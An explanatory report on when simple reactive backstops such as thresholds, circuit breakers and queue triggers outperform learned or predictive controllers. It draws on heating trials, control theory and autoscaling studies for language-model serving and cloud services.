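# When simple reactive backstops outperform learned predictive controllers under novel conditions

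## What are anticipatory controllers and reactive backstops?

An anticipatory controller is an automatic system that acts on a forecast, before the predicted change shows up in any measurement. A reactive rule is a fixed instruction that compares a current measurement with a set value and acts on the result, without making a forecast. Many systems contain both. For example, a web service may start extra servers at 8:30 because a model predicts heavy traffic at 9:00, and may also start one whenever too many requests are waiting. A video player can choose its picture quality by predicting the connection speed or by checking how many seconds of video it has stored.

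In many such systems the forecasting part is a learned controller, whose forecasts or decisions come from a model fitted to data or trained by trial and error. Learned controllers can do much better than a simple rule in conditions that resemble their training data, but when conditions stop resembling that data, the simple rule sometimes does better. Engineers therefore often keep a backstop, a simple reactive rule that acts when another controller has failed or may be failing.

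### Acting on a forecast and acting on a measurement

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on when the reading falls below the setting. Control engineers call this feedback, because the result of each action comes back as the next measurement. A system that starts warming the house at four in the morning because frost is forecast for six uses feedforward. It corrects for a disturbance before the room temperature changes. A disturbance is anything, other than the controller's own action, that pushes the controlled quantity off its target. Textbook feedforward measures a disturbance that has already begun, and an anticipatory controller extends this to disturbances that are forecast but have not yet begun.

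The teaching slides *Feedforward and Ratio Control* use the example of a boiler drum, where the water level has to stay steady while the rest of the plant draws off steam. Feedback on the level handles sudden changes in steam demand poorly, because the drum holds little liquid and the level moves fast. Feedforward measures the steam flow and adjusts the water supply before the level moves. This requires at least a rough model of how the steam and water flows affect the level, and errors in the model make the correction less accurate. Plants normally use both, with feedback correcting for model errors and unmeasured disturbances.

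In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested two learned anticipatory controllers in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. Each ran for about a month, in different winters. Every hour, the controller used forecasts of outdoor temperature and sunshine to plan the next 24 hours of heating, then sent a temperature setting to the heat pump's thermostat, which still handled moment-to-moment control. One controller used a model of the house that the researchers had fitted beforehand, while the other adjusted its model every night. A fixed layer of software blocked any setting below 17 °C, which limited how cold a bad plan could make the house.

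After correction for the weather, the fixed-model controller used about 18% less heating energy than the thermostat alone, and the adapting controller used about 21% less. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 4 to 31% and 3 to 38%. Some of the saving came from a cooler house, since the indoor temperature averaged 19.9 °C under the thermostat alone, 19.1 °C under the fixed-model controller and 18.3 °C under the adapting one. Correcting for indoor temperature as well reduces the savings to 11% and 8%. The thermostat alone had the best comfort score, and the occupants complained three times while the adapting controller was running.

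### Trips, breakers and queues

A threshold trip is a backstop that stops or overrides the system when one measured value crosses a set limit. For example, a boiler's pressure switch might cut the burner at 10 bar, whatever the main controller is commanding. The 17 °C floor in the Indiana house is similar, but it limited the command and relied on the thermostat to measure the temperature.

A circuit breaker, in software, cuts off a failing component after repeated errors and later tests whether to reconnect it. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states, whose names follow the electrical device, so that "closed" means that traffic flows:

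- Closed: requests pass through to the component while the breaker counts recent failures. Too many failures within a set period open it.
- Open: requests no longer reach the component. They fail at once or receive a default answer, and a timer runs.
- Half-open: when the timer expires, a few trial requests go through. If they succeed the breaker closes again, and a single failure reopens it and restarts the timer.

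In the sample code in Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014), the breaker opens after five consecutive timeouts and allows a trial call a tenth of a second later. An online shop might put such a breaker in front of its recommendation model. After five consecutive timeouts, the page would show bestsellers until a trial request succeeds.

A queue trigger adds capacity when the number of waiting jobs passes a set limit. A photo-printing service might start one more machine whenever more than 100 orders are waiting, without estimating how many more will arrive. Queue length can also be used to turn work away instead of adding capacity, as with the circuit breakers Fowler mentions, which open when a queue fills up.

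An activation is any occasion on which a backstop acts. A handover is a transfer of control between the learned controller and the backstop, in either direction. A queue trigger can activate without a handover, since the forecasting part may keep running undisturbed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with an example of a handover. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a 9 g turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In the paper's terms, the pilot was the primary controller, and the rest of the system consisted of a monitor and a backup controller. The design does not depend on how the primary controller works, so it can also back up a neural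 network. Calling it "reactive" is a slight stretch, because it has to project the flight path a short way ahead to detect an imminent collision.

### Three kinds of novelty

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which the model is used. The term covers situations that have little in common, and a forecast can fail for a different reason in each.

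A familiar pattern can occur at an unfamiliar time. Suppose a family leaves the house at eight every weekday, but one Tuesday the school is shut and the family stays home. The heating model has plenty of data on days with people at home, nearly all from weekends. It can model an occupied house adequately, but it predicts an empty one because it is a Tuesday.

A size outside the range of the training data poses a different problem. A model fitted to winters that stayed above −10 °C has to extrapolate on a night of −25 °C. The physics may be unchanged, but the model was fitted without any data to constrain its predictions at that temperature.

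The relation between input and effect can also change. The heat pump may leak refrigerant and produce half as much heat for the same command, or the owners may put in new windows. The controller's plan will then be wrong even if the weather forecast is perfect. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 6,000 simulated buildings with separate tests for two changes of this kind, one in how the building responds to heating and the other in which equipment the controller can operate. It also tests new goals and entirely different types of building. The paper starts from the premise that learned controllers remain brittle under all of these changes.

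Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the usual causes of shift in computer networks, such as training in simulators, too little data, routing changes and equipment failures. They add that a learned controller's own decisions can lead it into situations its training never covered. A model can also have a relation wrong without any shift. In the Indiana house, the adapting controller came to treat sunshine as cooling the building, probably in part because its training data came from weeks when the thermostat setting hardly moved.

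### Why a fixed rule can survive

For a changed relation, a little algebra shows the difference between the two approaches. Let y be the deviation from the target, d the disturbance and u the controller's action, and let the deviation settle at

y = k·u + g·d

where k is the strength of the heater and g the strength of the weather's effect on the house. A feedforward controller with a correct model chooses u = −(g/k)·d, and the two terms cancel. Now let the true strength of the heater change to k′ while the model still contains k. What remains is

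y = (1 − k′/k)·g·d

If the heater has lost half its strength, half the disturbance gets through. If it has doubled in strength, the bracket equals −1, and the house ends up as far off target as it would have been with no control, but in the opposite direction. Skogestad (2009), in *Feedback*, simulated these two cases and ran a feedback controller on the same plant. The feedback controller was hardly affected, because it keeps adding correction as long as an error remains. A wrong k therefore changes the speed of the recovery but not the end point.

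In *Feedforward Control under the Presence of Uncertainty*, Faanes and Skogestad state the general result that the fraction of the disturbance that gets past an ideal feedforward controller equals the relative error of its model. Feedforward therefore helps when that error is below 100% and does harm when it is above. Smaller errors can combine to reach this limit. If the heater is 33% stronger than modeled and the weather's effect is 33% weaker, the ratio between them is off by a factor of about two, and feedforward no longer helps.

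Feedback is robust because, in the words of the slides quoted earlier, it corrects a deviation "regardless of the source and type of disturbance". A thermostat responds to a cold room in the same way whether the cause is a frost or an open window. This works only if the sensor works, the heater has capacity to spare, and more heating makes the room warmer. Performance also depends heavily on which quantity is controlled. Skogestad compares two rules for a marathon runner. Keeping a constant speed works well on a flat course in still air, but keeping a constant heart rate stays close to the best policy over hills and in wind as well, because the right heart rate barely depends on either.

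Not every fixed rule works well everywhere. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026) provides four hand-written controllers for a building-control competition, and none of them is best in all the simulated scenarios. In hot, humid weather, holding one comfort band around the clock can beat the more refined rules. Some models also do well under novel conditions. *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) describes a controller for the same competition that estimates each new building's behaviour while it runs. On unseen buildings, its penalty score was 0.156 times that of the organisers' standard feedback controller. A model that corrects itself from new measurements gains some of the advantages of feedback, which is a good reason to check whether a learned controller's model is frozen.

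### What the rule gives up

The first drawback of feedback is that it acts late. It does nothing until a deviation exists, and its correction is then held up by the actuation delay, the time between a decision to act and its effect. Skogestad's feedback loop, tuned to respond within about one second, tolerated one second of extra delay, but began to oscillate at two and became unstable at three. The same delays barely affected the feedforward controller. So the simple rule does better when the strength of the effect has changed, but the forecast can do better when the delay has changed.

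A rule without foresight also wastes energy. On one cold day in the Indiana house, the thermostat alone used 92.9 kWh and turned on the inefficient backup heater three times. On similar days, the two forecasting controllers used 85 and 79.4 kWh and turned on the backup heater once each, though the house was again cooler under the controller that used less energy.

Finally, the rule cannot respond to anything it does not measure. The Indiana thermostat had its own sensor in one spot, and it often shut the heating off when that spot was warm enough, before the air from the whole house had reached the planned temperature. Similarly, a software circuit breaker that counts only timeouts will keep letting requests through to a model that promptly returns wrong numbers.

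### Two comparisons

The claim that simple rules beat learned controllers can refer to either of two experiments. The first compares the rule alone with the learned controller alone, and the second tests a learned controller with and without a backstop. The result of one experiment doesn't determine the result of the other. The boiler's pressure switch would be a hopeless controller by itself, since it does nothing below 10 bar, but it may still be the most valuable part of the boiler. Conversely, a rule that outperforms the learned controller in novel conditions is useless as a backstop if the system never hands control to it.

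When the rule and the learned controller run separately, a fair test gives them the same information and the same range of actions. Otherwise, one may win only because it has a better sensor. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) gives its hand-written heating and cooling rule the same measurements, action limits and comfort band as its learned controllers.

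Rotman and colleagues compared a learned video-streaming player called Pensieve with a rule that picks the picture quality from the amount of buffered video. Pensieve won on all six datasets when it was trained and tested on data from the same source. It usually lost when the sources differed, and sometimes did worse than choosing the quality at random. They then tested three versions of Pensieve that switched to the rule on signs of uncertainty. These did somewhat worse than plain Pensieve on familiar data, but all three had better worst, average and median scores across 30 unfamiliar pairings of training and test data. One version still averaged below random choice, so a backstop can clearly improve a system without making it good enough to use.

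The Indiana trial does not answer either question exactly. Both forecasting controllers worked through the thermostat and above the 17 °C floor, so the savings of 18% and 21% compare a layered system with the rule alone and do not show how much the floor contributed. Operators of layered systems face the same difficulty every day because one component can hide another's failure by making up for it, which is called masking. If they watch only the combined result, they may not notice that the learned part has stopped working and the system is relying on the backstop.

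## When is reacting too late?

A reactive rule is too late when demand can outgrow a system's capacity before more can be added. The rule needs spare capacity equal to the growth rate of demand multiplied by the actuation delay, which is the time it takes to add capacity. Most of the evidence comes from autoscaling, in which software adjusts an online service's computing capacity as traffic changes. Large language model services are a hard case because a new copy of the model can take minutes to start.

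### Growth multiplied by delay

Suppose demand grows by g requests per second every second, and a new replica (a running copy of the service) is ready Δ seconds after the rule calls for it. Demand rises by g·Δ during the wait. If each replica serves c requests per second, the number of spare replicas that must already be running when the rule acts is

spare replicas = g·Δ / c, rounded up

For example, suppose demand grows by 0.05 requests per second each second, and a replica takes 180 seconds to start and serves 8 requests per second. Demand rises by 9 requests per second before a new replica is ready. One spare replica covers only 8 of those, so the rule needs two. If a replica starts in 5 seconds, demand rises by only 0.25 requests per second, which is about 3% of what one replica can serve, and most fleets have that much spare capacity.

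Without any slack, a queue forms, and its length grows with the square of the delay. The shortfall after t seconds is g·t, so g·Δ²/2 requests are waiting when the new replica starts. That is 810 requests with a 180-second delay and less than one with a 5-second delay. Even if demand then stops growing and two replicas start together, they have only 7 requests per second of spare capacity, so clearing the 810 requests takes almost two more minutes.

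An operator can build the reserve into the rule by making it act below full utilization, but the right limit depends on fleet size. In the 180-second example, the rule should act at 71 requests per second for ten replicas, which is 89% of their capacity of 80. For two replicas, which can serve 16, it should act at 7, or 44%. The operator also has to guess the growth rate in advance.

A controller that forecasts demand Δ seconds ahead needs a reserve only to cover its forecast error. If it estimates the growth rate g as ĝ, that error is |g − ĝ|·Δ. A reactive rule is equivalent to setting ĝ to zero, so any estimate between zero and twice the true growth rate gives a smaller error. Faanes and Skogestad found the same 100% limit on model error for feedforward control.

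### What the standard rules do

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software on clusters of computers, and it includes a reactive autoscaler. As Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* explains, the autoscaler reads a measurement every 15 seconds by default and computes

desired replicas = current replicas × (measured value / target value), rounded up

If four replicas are running at 90% processor use and the target is 60%, the autoscaler increases the count to six. It does nothing if the ratio of measured use to the target is within 10% of 1. If the operator specifies several measurements, it computes a replica count for each and uses the largest. By default it scales up without waiting, and every 15 seconds it can double the number of replicas or add four, whichever is more. When scaling down, it uses the highest count it has computed in the past five minutes, so it keeps the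 extra capacity for a while after a peak.

KEDA is an add-on that lets the same autoscaler use other signals, such as the length of a queue. In an example from KEDA's *ScaledObject specification*, the target is five messages per replica, so 20 waiting messages lead to four replicas. When nothing is running, KEDA checks the queue every 30 seconds by default and starts the first replica itself, and Kubernetes handles further scaling.

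A rule that can double the number of replicas every 15 seconds is rarely the slowest part of scaling, because the new replicas still have to start. The overload continues while they do, so a naive rule would keep adding more. Kubernetes limits this by counting replicas that are still starting as using none of the measured resource, which makes the next increase smaller.

A slow start does little harm if the work can wait. Kubernetes (2026) introduced a feature that lets the autoscaler remove every replica when a queue is empty, and recommended it for work that can sit in a durable queue. A batch of photos can wait three minutes for processing, but someone talking to a chatbot will probably not wait that long for a reply.

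### How long a start takes

The Δ in the formula is the time from the rise in demand to a working replica. *InferScale* (Huang, 2026) measured this delay for an image-recognition model on a Microsoft cloud cluster. A replica took about 21 seconds to start, but the whole reaction took 60 to 90 seconds, because the autoscaler first had to collect the measurement, detect the threshold crossing and create the replica.

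Language models take longer to start. In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) measured start times of around 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those with about 70 billion and 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion. If the cluster also has to obtain new machines, the delay can be much longer. Two Adobe engineers, Nagaraj and Karthik, described one such delay in an article for CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. Traffic spiked at 06:00 and crossed the autoscaler's threshold at 06:05, but the first new GPU machines were not ready until 06:45. By then the spike was over, and users had seen error rates of 15 to 20%.

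Shortening the delay also helps a reactive rule. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, found that the model Qwen2.5-7B took 74.3 seconds to start, but loading its weights took only 6.9 seconds. Much of the rest was compilation and setup that every server repeated. Their system shares some of this work between servers and does some of it in advance. On two test servers, it cut the start times of six models from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds. At the growth rate in the example above, cutting the delay from 85 seconds to 21 reduces the necessary reserve from about 4 requests per second to 1.

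### Adding foresight one part at a time

Liu and Hu (2026), in *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving*, asked which parts of a predictive autoscaler matter when new replicas are slow to start. They simulated language-model serving with replicas that took 180 seconds to start. The traffic came from ServeGen, a generator fitted to 3.5 billion requests on an Alibaba platform, and it surged from 5 to 15 requests per second. A request counted as a violation if the first token of the answer (a word or part of a word) took more than two seconds to appear. Each controller ran with five random seeds.

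The simplest controller, a Kubernetes-style rule with a target of 8 requests per second per replica, had violations on 52.5% of its requests. The next controller counted tokens instead of requests, because a 4,096-token prompt needs roughly 16 times as much initial computation as a 256-token one. It still reacted only to current demand, but violations fell to 20.9%.

Adding lookahead reduced them to 1.44%. Every 15 seconds, this controller smooths its measurements, takes the slope between the last two smoothed values and extends the line:

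forecast = smoothed demand + slope × (Δ − 7.5 seconds)

The 7.5 seconds correct for the interval over which the lookahead controller measures the slope. Suppose the smoothed rate of generated tokens rises from 1,900 to 1,960 per second in 15 seconds. The slope is 4 tokens per second per second, and the forecast is 1,960 + 4 × 172.5 = 2,650 tokens per second. In the simulator, a replica can generate 500 tokens per second, so the lookahead controller orders six replicas, while a rule based on current demand orders four.

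A safety margin then cut violations to 0.54%. It adds 1.5 times the typical size of recent forecast errors, with a cap to keep the margin from growing too large when the delay is long. Liu and Hu also tried Kalman filters, which combine a model of how demand moves with noisy measurements, weighting each by its estimated reliability.

| Controller | Violations (mean ± standard deviation) | Average replicas |
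|---|---|---|
| Request count, reactive | 52.5 ± 3.1% | 2.1 |
| Token count, reactive | 20.9 ± 1.2% | 4.8 |
| Queue and memory thresholds, reactive | 19.0 ± 1.2% | 6.0 |
| Token count with lookahead | 1.44 ± 0.68% | 9.9 |
| Token count with lookahead and margin | 0.54 ± 0.32% | 9.5 |
| Kalman filter on demand, with margin | 5.91 ± 6.9% | 9.2 |
| Kalman filter on demand, queue and memory, with margin | 0.47 ± 0.30% | 11.1 |
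| Fixed fleet of eight | 0.18 ± 0.06% | 8.0 |

The simulator overestimates the time to the first token by a factor of about two, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. In a separate simulation, Liu and Hu varied the startup delay. The reactive rules got steadily worse as the delay grew, while the predictors with a margin stayed near zero violations up to a delay of at least five minutes.

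### What the winning controller had going for it

By the paper's capacity figures, the request-count rule would have failed even if replicas started instantly, so the first step in the comparison, from 52.5% to 20.9%, has little to do with delay. The average answer in the workload was 244 tokens long, so a replica that generates 500 tokens per second can serve about two requests per second, and the peak of 15 requests per second requires eight replicas. The rule had a target of 8 requests per replica and would have ordered two.

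The drop from 20.9% to 1.44% comes from accounting for delay, and it is strong evidence for anticipation but not for learning from history. The smoothing gives each new measurement a weight of 30%, so after five minutes an old measurement has less than 0.1% of its original influence. The controller keeps no record of earlier days' traffic and doesn't need today's to resemble it, so this report classes it as anticipatory but not learned. More complexity didn't reliably help. The simpler Kalman filter had more violations than plain lookahead and varied widely between runs, which Liu and Hu attribute to its assumption of steady trends in bursty traffic. The larger filter had marginally fewer violations than the winner but used 17% more replicas.

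The predictor with a margin also ran about twice as many replicas as the reactive token rule, averaging 9.5 against 4.8. Doubling the fleet would have prevented some violations without any forecast. Liu and Hu reply that they tried neighboring thresholds for the request-count rule and for a KEDA queue rule, and that none kept violations low without over-provisioning almost as much as a fixed fleet. The start delay may explain why. If demand climbs to its peak within one start time, then g·Δ is the entire climb, and a reactive rule with enough reserve has to keep the peak fleet running all the time.

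That reply doesn't fully settle the matter, because the threshold search left out the token-counting rule, the predictor's closest rival, and the paper gives no figures for it. Over-provisioning was also not very expensive in this test, since the fixed fleet of eight had the fewest violations and was smaller than the predictor's average fleet. However, Liu and Hu chose the number eight after seeing the workload, which no operator can do. They attribute the predictor's extra 1.5 replicas to not knowing the peak in advance.

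A follow-up test of the timing used real hardware, running Qwen2.5-7B on one to four GPUs with a 60-second pause added to each start. Traffic rose from 5 to 15 requests per second and fell back within five minutes. A KEDA rule that acted when more than five requests were waiting scaled up after about 90 seconds, and its new replica was ready at 150 seconds, 45 seconds into the overload. The predictor scaled up after 45 seconds, and its replica was ready at 105 seconds, when the overload began. Violations were 63.5% with the KEDA rule and 3.7% with the predictor.

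But the predictor also had a better signal, because it counted both running and waiting requests, while the KEDA rule counted only waiting ones. When the predictor acted, the number of active requests had already climbed from 0 to 19, but no queue had formed. A simple threshold on active requests might have fired almost as early, but the test did not include one.

Huang's experiments suggest that the choice of signals an autoscaler uses matters a lot. Huang's autoscaler, InferScale, combines a short trend forecast with a rule for sudden growth, and it uses the request rate and response times as well as the queue. In the main test, traffic rose in steps from 2 to 18 requests per second over about three minutes. At that pace, demand grows by 5 to 8 requests per second during a reaction time of 60 to 90 seconds. Each replica could serve 2 or 3 requests per second, so a reactive rule would have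 needed two to four spare replicas to cover the growth.

Kubernetes' autoscaler, driven by queue length, met the response-time target 47.8% of the time with an average of 2.1 replicas. InferScale met it 65.3% of the time with 5.5, so replica use was again unequal. Without its forecast, InferScale still reached 59.5%, so most of its advantage came from something other than prediction. The 5.8-point drop is also smaller than the full system's 9-point standard deviation across three runs. When load changed more gradually, the gap between InferScale and the queue rule shrank to 5.4 points (80.3% against 74.9%, in single runs), and InferScale used slightly fewer replicas.

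### Keeping capacity instead of predicting demand

*AutoScale* (Gandhi, Harchol-Balter and colleagues, 2012) tested a web workload under six traffic patterns on 38 physical servers, each of which took 260 seconds to switch on. The target was for 95% of requests to finish within 400 to 500 milliseconds. A plain reactive rule typically missed this target by a factor of 10 to 20. Keeping extra capacity on permanently fixed the problem, but the amount needed ranged from 50% to 200% depending on the traffic pattern, so no single setting suited all six.

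On a load pattern that was low at night and high in the daytime, a plain reactive rule used 6.2 servers on average, and its 95th-percentile response time was 11 seconds. A predictor that extended a fitted line 260 seconds ahead still had a response time of 2.5 seconds, with 11.8 servers. Another controller with no forecast did much better, at 491 milliseconds with 7.2 servers. It switched servers on exactly as the plain rule did, but it left an idle server running for two minutes before switching it off. It also packed requests onto as few servers as possible, so that only the surplus ones became idle.

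The two-minute wait keeps capacity from the last burst available for the next one. It helps less when a burst is much larger than those just before it, and this controller took 854 milliseconds on the pattern with one big spike. The wait may also explain part of the disagreement with Liu and Hu. Their predictors kept capacity for five minutes before scaling down, while the line-fitting predictor in the older experiment could switch servers off as soon as its forecast fell. Some of the benefit that Liu and Hu attribute to lookahead may therefore come from slow scale-down.

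Gandhi and colleagues also shortened the switch-on time artificially. On the day-and-night pattern, the plain reactive rule nearly caught up once the delay fell below about 100 seconds. With a 20-second delay, it was still almost twice as slow as the more patient controller on the big spike. No fixed number of seconds marks when reacting becomes too late, because even a short delay can matter if demand rises steeply enough.

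In another test, each request required twice as much work while the number of requests stayed the same. This changed the relation between input and effect, and the controller that had done so well failed badly, with a 95th-percentile response time of over 51 seconds. It set capacity by the request rate, which had not changed, so it added no servers. The predictors failed too, since even a perfect forecast of the request rate would have missed the change. The number of requests in the system does rise when requests get heavier or servers slow down, which makes it a safer signal for unfamiliar conditions, but it rises faster than the capacity needed. When the request rate at one server doubled, the number of requests there rose from 10 to 32, so a rule that scales capacity in proportion to that number would order about three times the capacity when only twice as much is needed.

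### Jumps without warning

If demand jumps, there is no trend to extrapolate, and the reserve has to cover the whole jump. In a separate experiment, Huang raised traffic from 20 to 120 requests per second for about a minute, with replicas that took 45 seconds to start. A reactive rule based on an external metric missed the response-time target in 60 of the 61 seconds. A fixed fleet of six replicas met the target but had to run all the time. Huang concludes that a sudden step remains hard for InferScale as well.

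A long history can help here if the jump is a regular event, such as a ticket sale every Friday at ten. A model trained on past weeks can order capacity at 9:50, when the current trend is still flat. However, the evidence that learned autoscalers do better in practice is weaker than their reported gains suggest. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, found that the gains reported for learned autoscalers are larger than those for other methods, but come only from testbeds and replays of recorded traffic and depend on the chosen baseline and workload.

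After their outage, the Adobe engineers trained a neural network on a week of GPU measurements to forecast demand ten minutes ahead. They now think a well-tuned ARIMA model, a much simpler statistical method, would probably have achieved 80% of the result with a tenth of the infrastructure. They also think reactive scaling is good enough when new machines are ready within 30 seconds.

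## What happens when demand departs from the forecast?

When demand departs from the forecast, an autoscaler needs a reactive rule to correct the error, and the outcome depends on how it combines that rule with the forecast. Many systems compute one capacity from the forecast and another from current load, then run the larger. This protects users when the forecast is too low, but the operator pays for unneeded machines when the forecast is too high. Other combinations waste less money but give users less protection.

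### Ways to combine a forecast with a rule

Suppose the forecast implies F servers and the reactive rule, which uses only current load, computes R. The simplest combination takes the larger:

capacity = max(F, R)

If F is 8 and R is 10, the system runs 10. Capacity never falls below R, so a forecast that is too low does no more harm than no forecast. This assumes that extra servers from the forecast don't distort the rule's calculation, which is true of the Kubernetes formula. Ten servers at 60% use do the same work as fifteen at 40%, and with a target of 60% the formula gives ten in both cases.

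The protection is only as good as the rule, which can still react too late to a sudden surge.

Nothing corrects a forecast that is too high. If F is 14 and R is 10, four surplus servers keep running until the forecast comes down. Even a forecast that is right on average leads to surplus servers. Suppose a service always needs 10 servers, and the forecast is 8 half of the time and 12 the other half. The system then runs 10 or 12 servers, an average of 11, and larger errors would raise that average.

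In a second design, the forecast sets only a floor, and the rule adjusts capacity freely above it. This gives the same number of servers as taking the larger of R and F, because the floor matters only when R is below F. The main difference is practical, since an operator can raise the floor for one evening and remove it afterwards without changing the rule.

In the third design, the rule can override the forecast. It may start a scaling action whenever the forecast has failed to trigger one, or it may take over completely after the forecast has been wrong for a while. An override can remove capacity added because of a mistaken forecast, which the other two designs can't do. But if the forecast alone can also trigger the removal of servers, a wrong prediction of falling demand can leave fewer running than the rule would have kept.

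### Netflix and Amazon

Netflix's *Scryer* (2013) describes an early predictive autoscaler that worked alongside a reactive one. Netflix's servers took 10 to 45 minutes to start, so Amazon's reactive autoscaler could not keep up with steep rises in traffic. During outages, traffic dropped and the reactive autoscaler removed servers, so a surge of retries hit a smaller fleet when the service came back. A forecast based on a normal evening would keep those servers running.

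According to the second part of *Scryer* (Yuan, Joshi and colleagues, 2013), the system predicted requests per second and divided by the number one server could handle to find how many servers it needed. It did not predict processor load, because load depends on how many servers the autoscaler has already started. One algorithm treated traffic as a sum of sine waves, dropped the small, fast ones as noise and used the smoothed value from one period earlier as its forecast. The other fitted a straight line to readings from the same time on previous days and extended it. The first algorithm smoothed away short daily spikes, and an outage could easily skew the second, so Scryer combined them.

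Both algorithms need traffic that repeats. Netflix kept Amazon's reactive autoscaler as a "safety net" for surges that Scryer could not predict. Netflix reported better performance, better availability and lower costs, but gave no figures.

Netflix was still combining the two approaches in 2025. *Techniques Netflix Uses to Weather Significant Demand Shifts* (Lynch, 2025) describes raising each service's minimum capacity before an expected event and removing the minimum afterwards. *How Netflix Shapes our Fleet for Efficiency and Reliability* (Lynch and C) gives the example of a service that goes from 25 servers to 300. Netflix sets the minimum a little low and lets reactive scaling add the rest, because a minimum that is too high leaves the whole fleet underused.

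If demand goes well past the floor, emergency thresholds that Netflix engineers call "hammers" add capacity quickly (InfoQ, 2025). If that is still too slow, services start turning away their least important requests. Faster reactive scaling has made forecast errors less harmful. One critical service now recovers from a tenfold spike in 3 to 4 minutes, down from 8 to 15. The engineers say that preparing for the worst case instead would be too expensive.

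Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a similar combination. In AWS's original announcement, *New*, the forecast scheduled a minimum capacity and a reactive policy adjusted capacity above it. In the current documentation, *How predictive scaling works*, each policy computes its own capacity and the group of servers runs the larger of the two. The forecast covers each of the next 48 hours and uses up to 14 days of history. It updates every six hours, so a change in traffic may take that long to affect it.

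Amazon's forecast can add servers but never removes them. Unless the operator also uses a reactive policy, the server group grows for predicted peaks and doesn't shrink afterwards. The reactive policy removes servers once both the forecast capacity and its own target have fallen.

A maximum size limits how many servers can be added when a forecast is far too high. Operators can let the forecast raise this maximum, but AWS warns that it then stays raised until someone lowers it. Predictive scaling starts in a mode that only displays forecasts, and AWS's *Evaluate your predictive scaling policies* advises operators to check the forecasts' accuracy before letting them control capacity. Even when the traffic forecast is accurate, the planned capacity can be wrong if the servers differ in size, because the calculation treats them all as equal.

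### The same peak with and without a schedule

In *FLAS*, Rampérez, Soriano and colleagues (2025) tested an autoscaler of the same name on the same surge under two conditions, with only one allowing the forecast to learn the surge's timing. The test service was a messaging system that matches incoming notifications to users' subscriptions, and its response time was supposed to stay below one second.

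Every second, FLAS predicts how steeply the response time will be rising at four future moments, the first being when a scaling action started now would finish. If the predicted rise is steep at enough of those moments, FLAS doubles the number of servers that do the matching. Otherwise, it doubles them if its last two estimates of the current response time were both above 750 milliseconds.

In the main test, the number of subscriptions rose to 80,000 within seconds and then fell back. When this happened at regular intervals, the forecast triggered scaling early, and the response time never exceeded the limit. When the peak came at an unpredictable time, the forecast missed it and the threshold rule took over. The service then exceeded the limit 0.78% of the time, averaged over 20 runs.

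How well the rule coped depended heavily on its settings. The researchers varied the threshold and the number of consecutive estimates that had to exceed it, and measured how long the service spent over the limit during the unpredictable peak:

| Threshold | One estimate | Two estimates | Three estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 ms | 0.18% | 0.78% | 6.14% |
| 800 ms | 1.56% | 5.21% | 5.71% |
| 900 ms | 2.27% | 2.73% | 7.79% |

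At 750 milliseconds, waiting for a third estimate increased the violations almost eightfold. One reason is that scaling takes longer when it starts late, because an overloaded service has to redistribute its subscriptions while working through a backlog. Adding servers took 2.9 seconds when the rule required one estimate and 5.4 seconds when it required three. Rampérez and colleagues still chose two estimates over one, so that FLAS would ignore spikes too short to be worth scaling for.

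The threshold also helped when demand grew smoothly. In another test, subscriptions rose by 500 per second until they passed 100,000. The predicted slope was too gentle to trigger scaling, and by the time it became steep, the response time would already have been far over the limit. The threshold rule triggered scaling first, and the service had no violations.

These results come from artificial workloads on one desktop computer, and the researchers tuned the settings on the same tests they report. Scaling took only a few seconds, so the unpredictable peak probably did much less damage than it would with slow-starting servers.

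FLAS has two further weaknesses as a backstop. It estimates "current" response time with a model fitted to memory use and other resource measurements, so unfamiliar conditions could make the forecast and the threshold rule fail together. Measuring response time directly would avoid this. The forecast alone can also halve the number of servers, so FLAS lacks the guarantee that comes with using the larger of the predictive and reactive server counts.

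### When the forecast stays wrong

A demand peak that lasts a few seconds ends before anyone could fit a new model. But if demand settles at a new level, the system has to correct the forecast or stop using it. *HYPA*, by Aykurt, Ursu and colleagues, presents a Kubernetes autoscaler that uses the larger of the reactive and predicted capacities and replaces its forecast when errors persist.

HYPA's forecast is a table of average traffic for every minute of the week, plus a constant. When traffic leaves a band of one standard deviation around the forecast, HYPA runs its reactive rule every 15 seconds instead of every three minutes. If traffic has been outside the band for more than three of the past six hours, HYPA collects 24 hours of new data and updates the model. One day covers only a seventh of the weekly table, so the update can probably correct the overall level of demand but not a changed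 weekly pattern. Because HYPA uses the larger of the capacities given by the forecast and the reactive rule, a lasting drop in demand would leave surplus servers running for at least 27 hours before the model was updated.

The researchers simulated HYPA on four periods of traffic, each two to five days long, from the bookmark-sharing site BibSonomy. They compared it with a forecast alone and a reactive rule alone, at several target levels of processor use. Each request needed half a second of processing.

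In the first period, the forecast alone did worst. Both HYPA and the reactive rule could keep 99% of requests under about 30 seconds, but the rule needed roughly 10% more server time. Thirty seconds is a very long time for a half-second request, so none of these systems handled the worst moments well. The second period was steady apart from two bursts, and HYPA did about as well as the rule. HYPA's advantage was largest in the third period. In the fourth, it could reach shorter completion times than the rule, but only by using much more server time.

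The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reactive rule, which ran at most once a minute. HYPA's own rule ran every 15 seconds (the Kubernetes default) during bursts. Some of HYPA's advantage may therefore come from checking more often rather than from the forecast.

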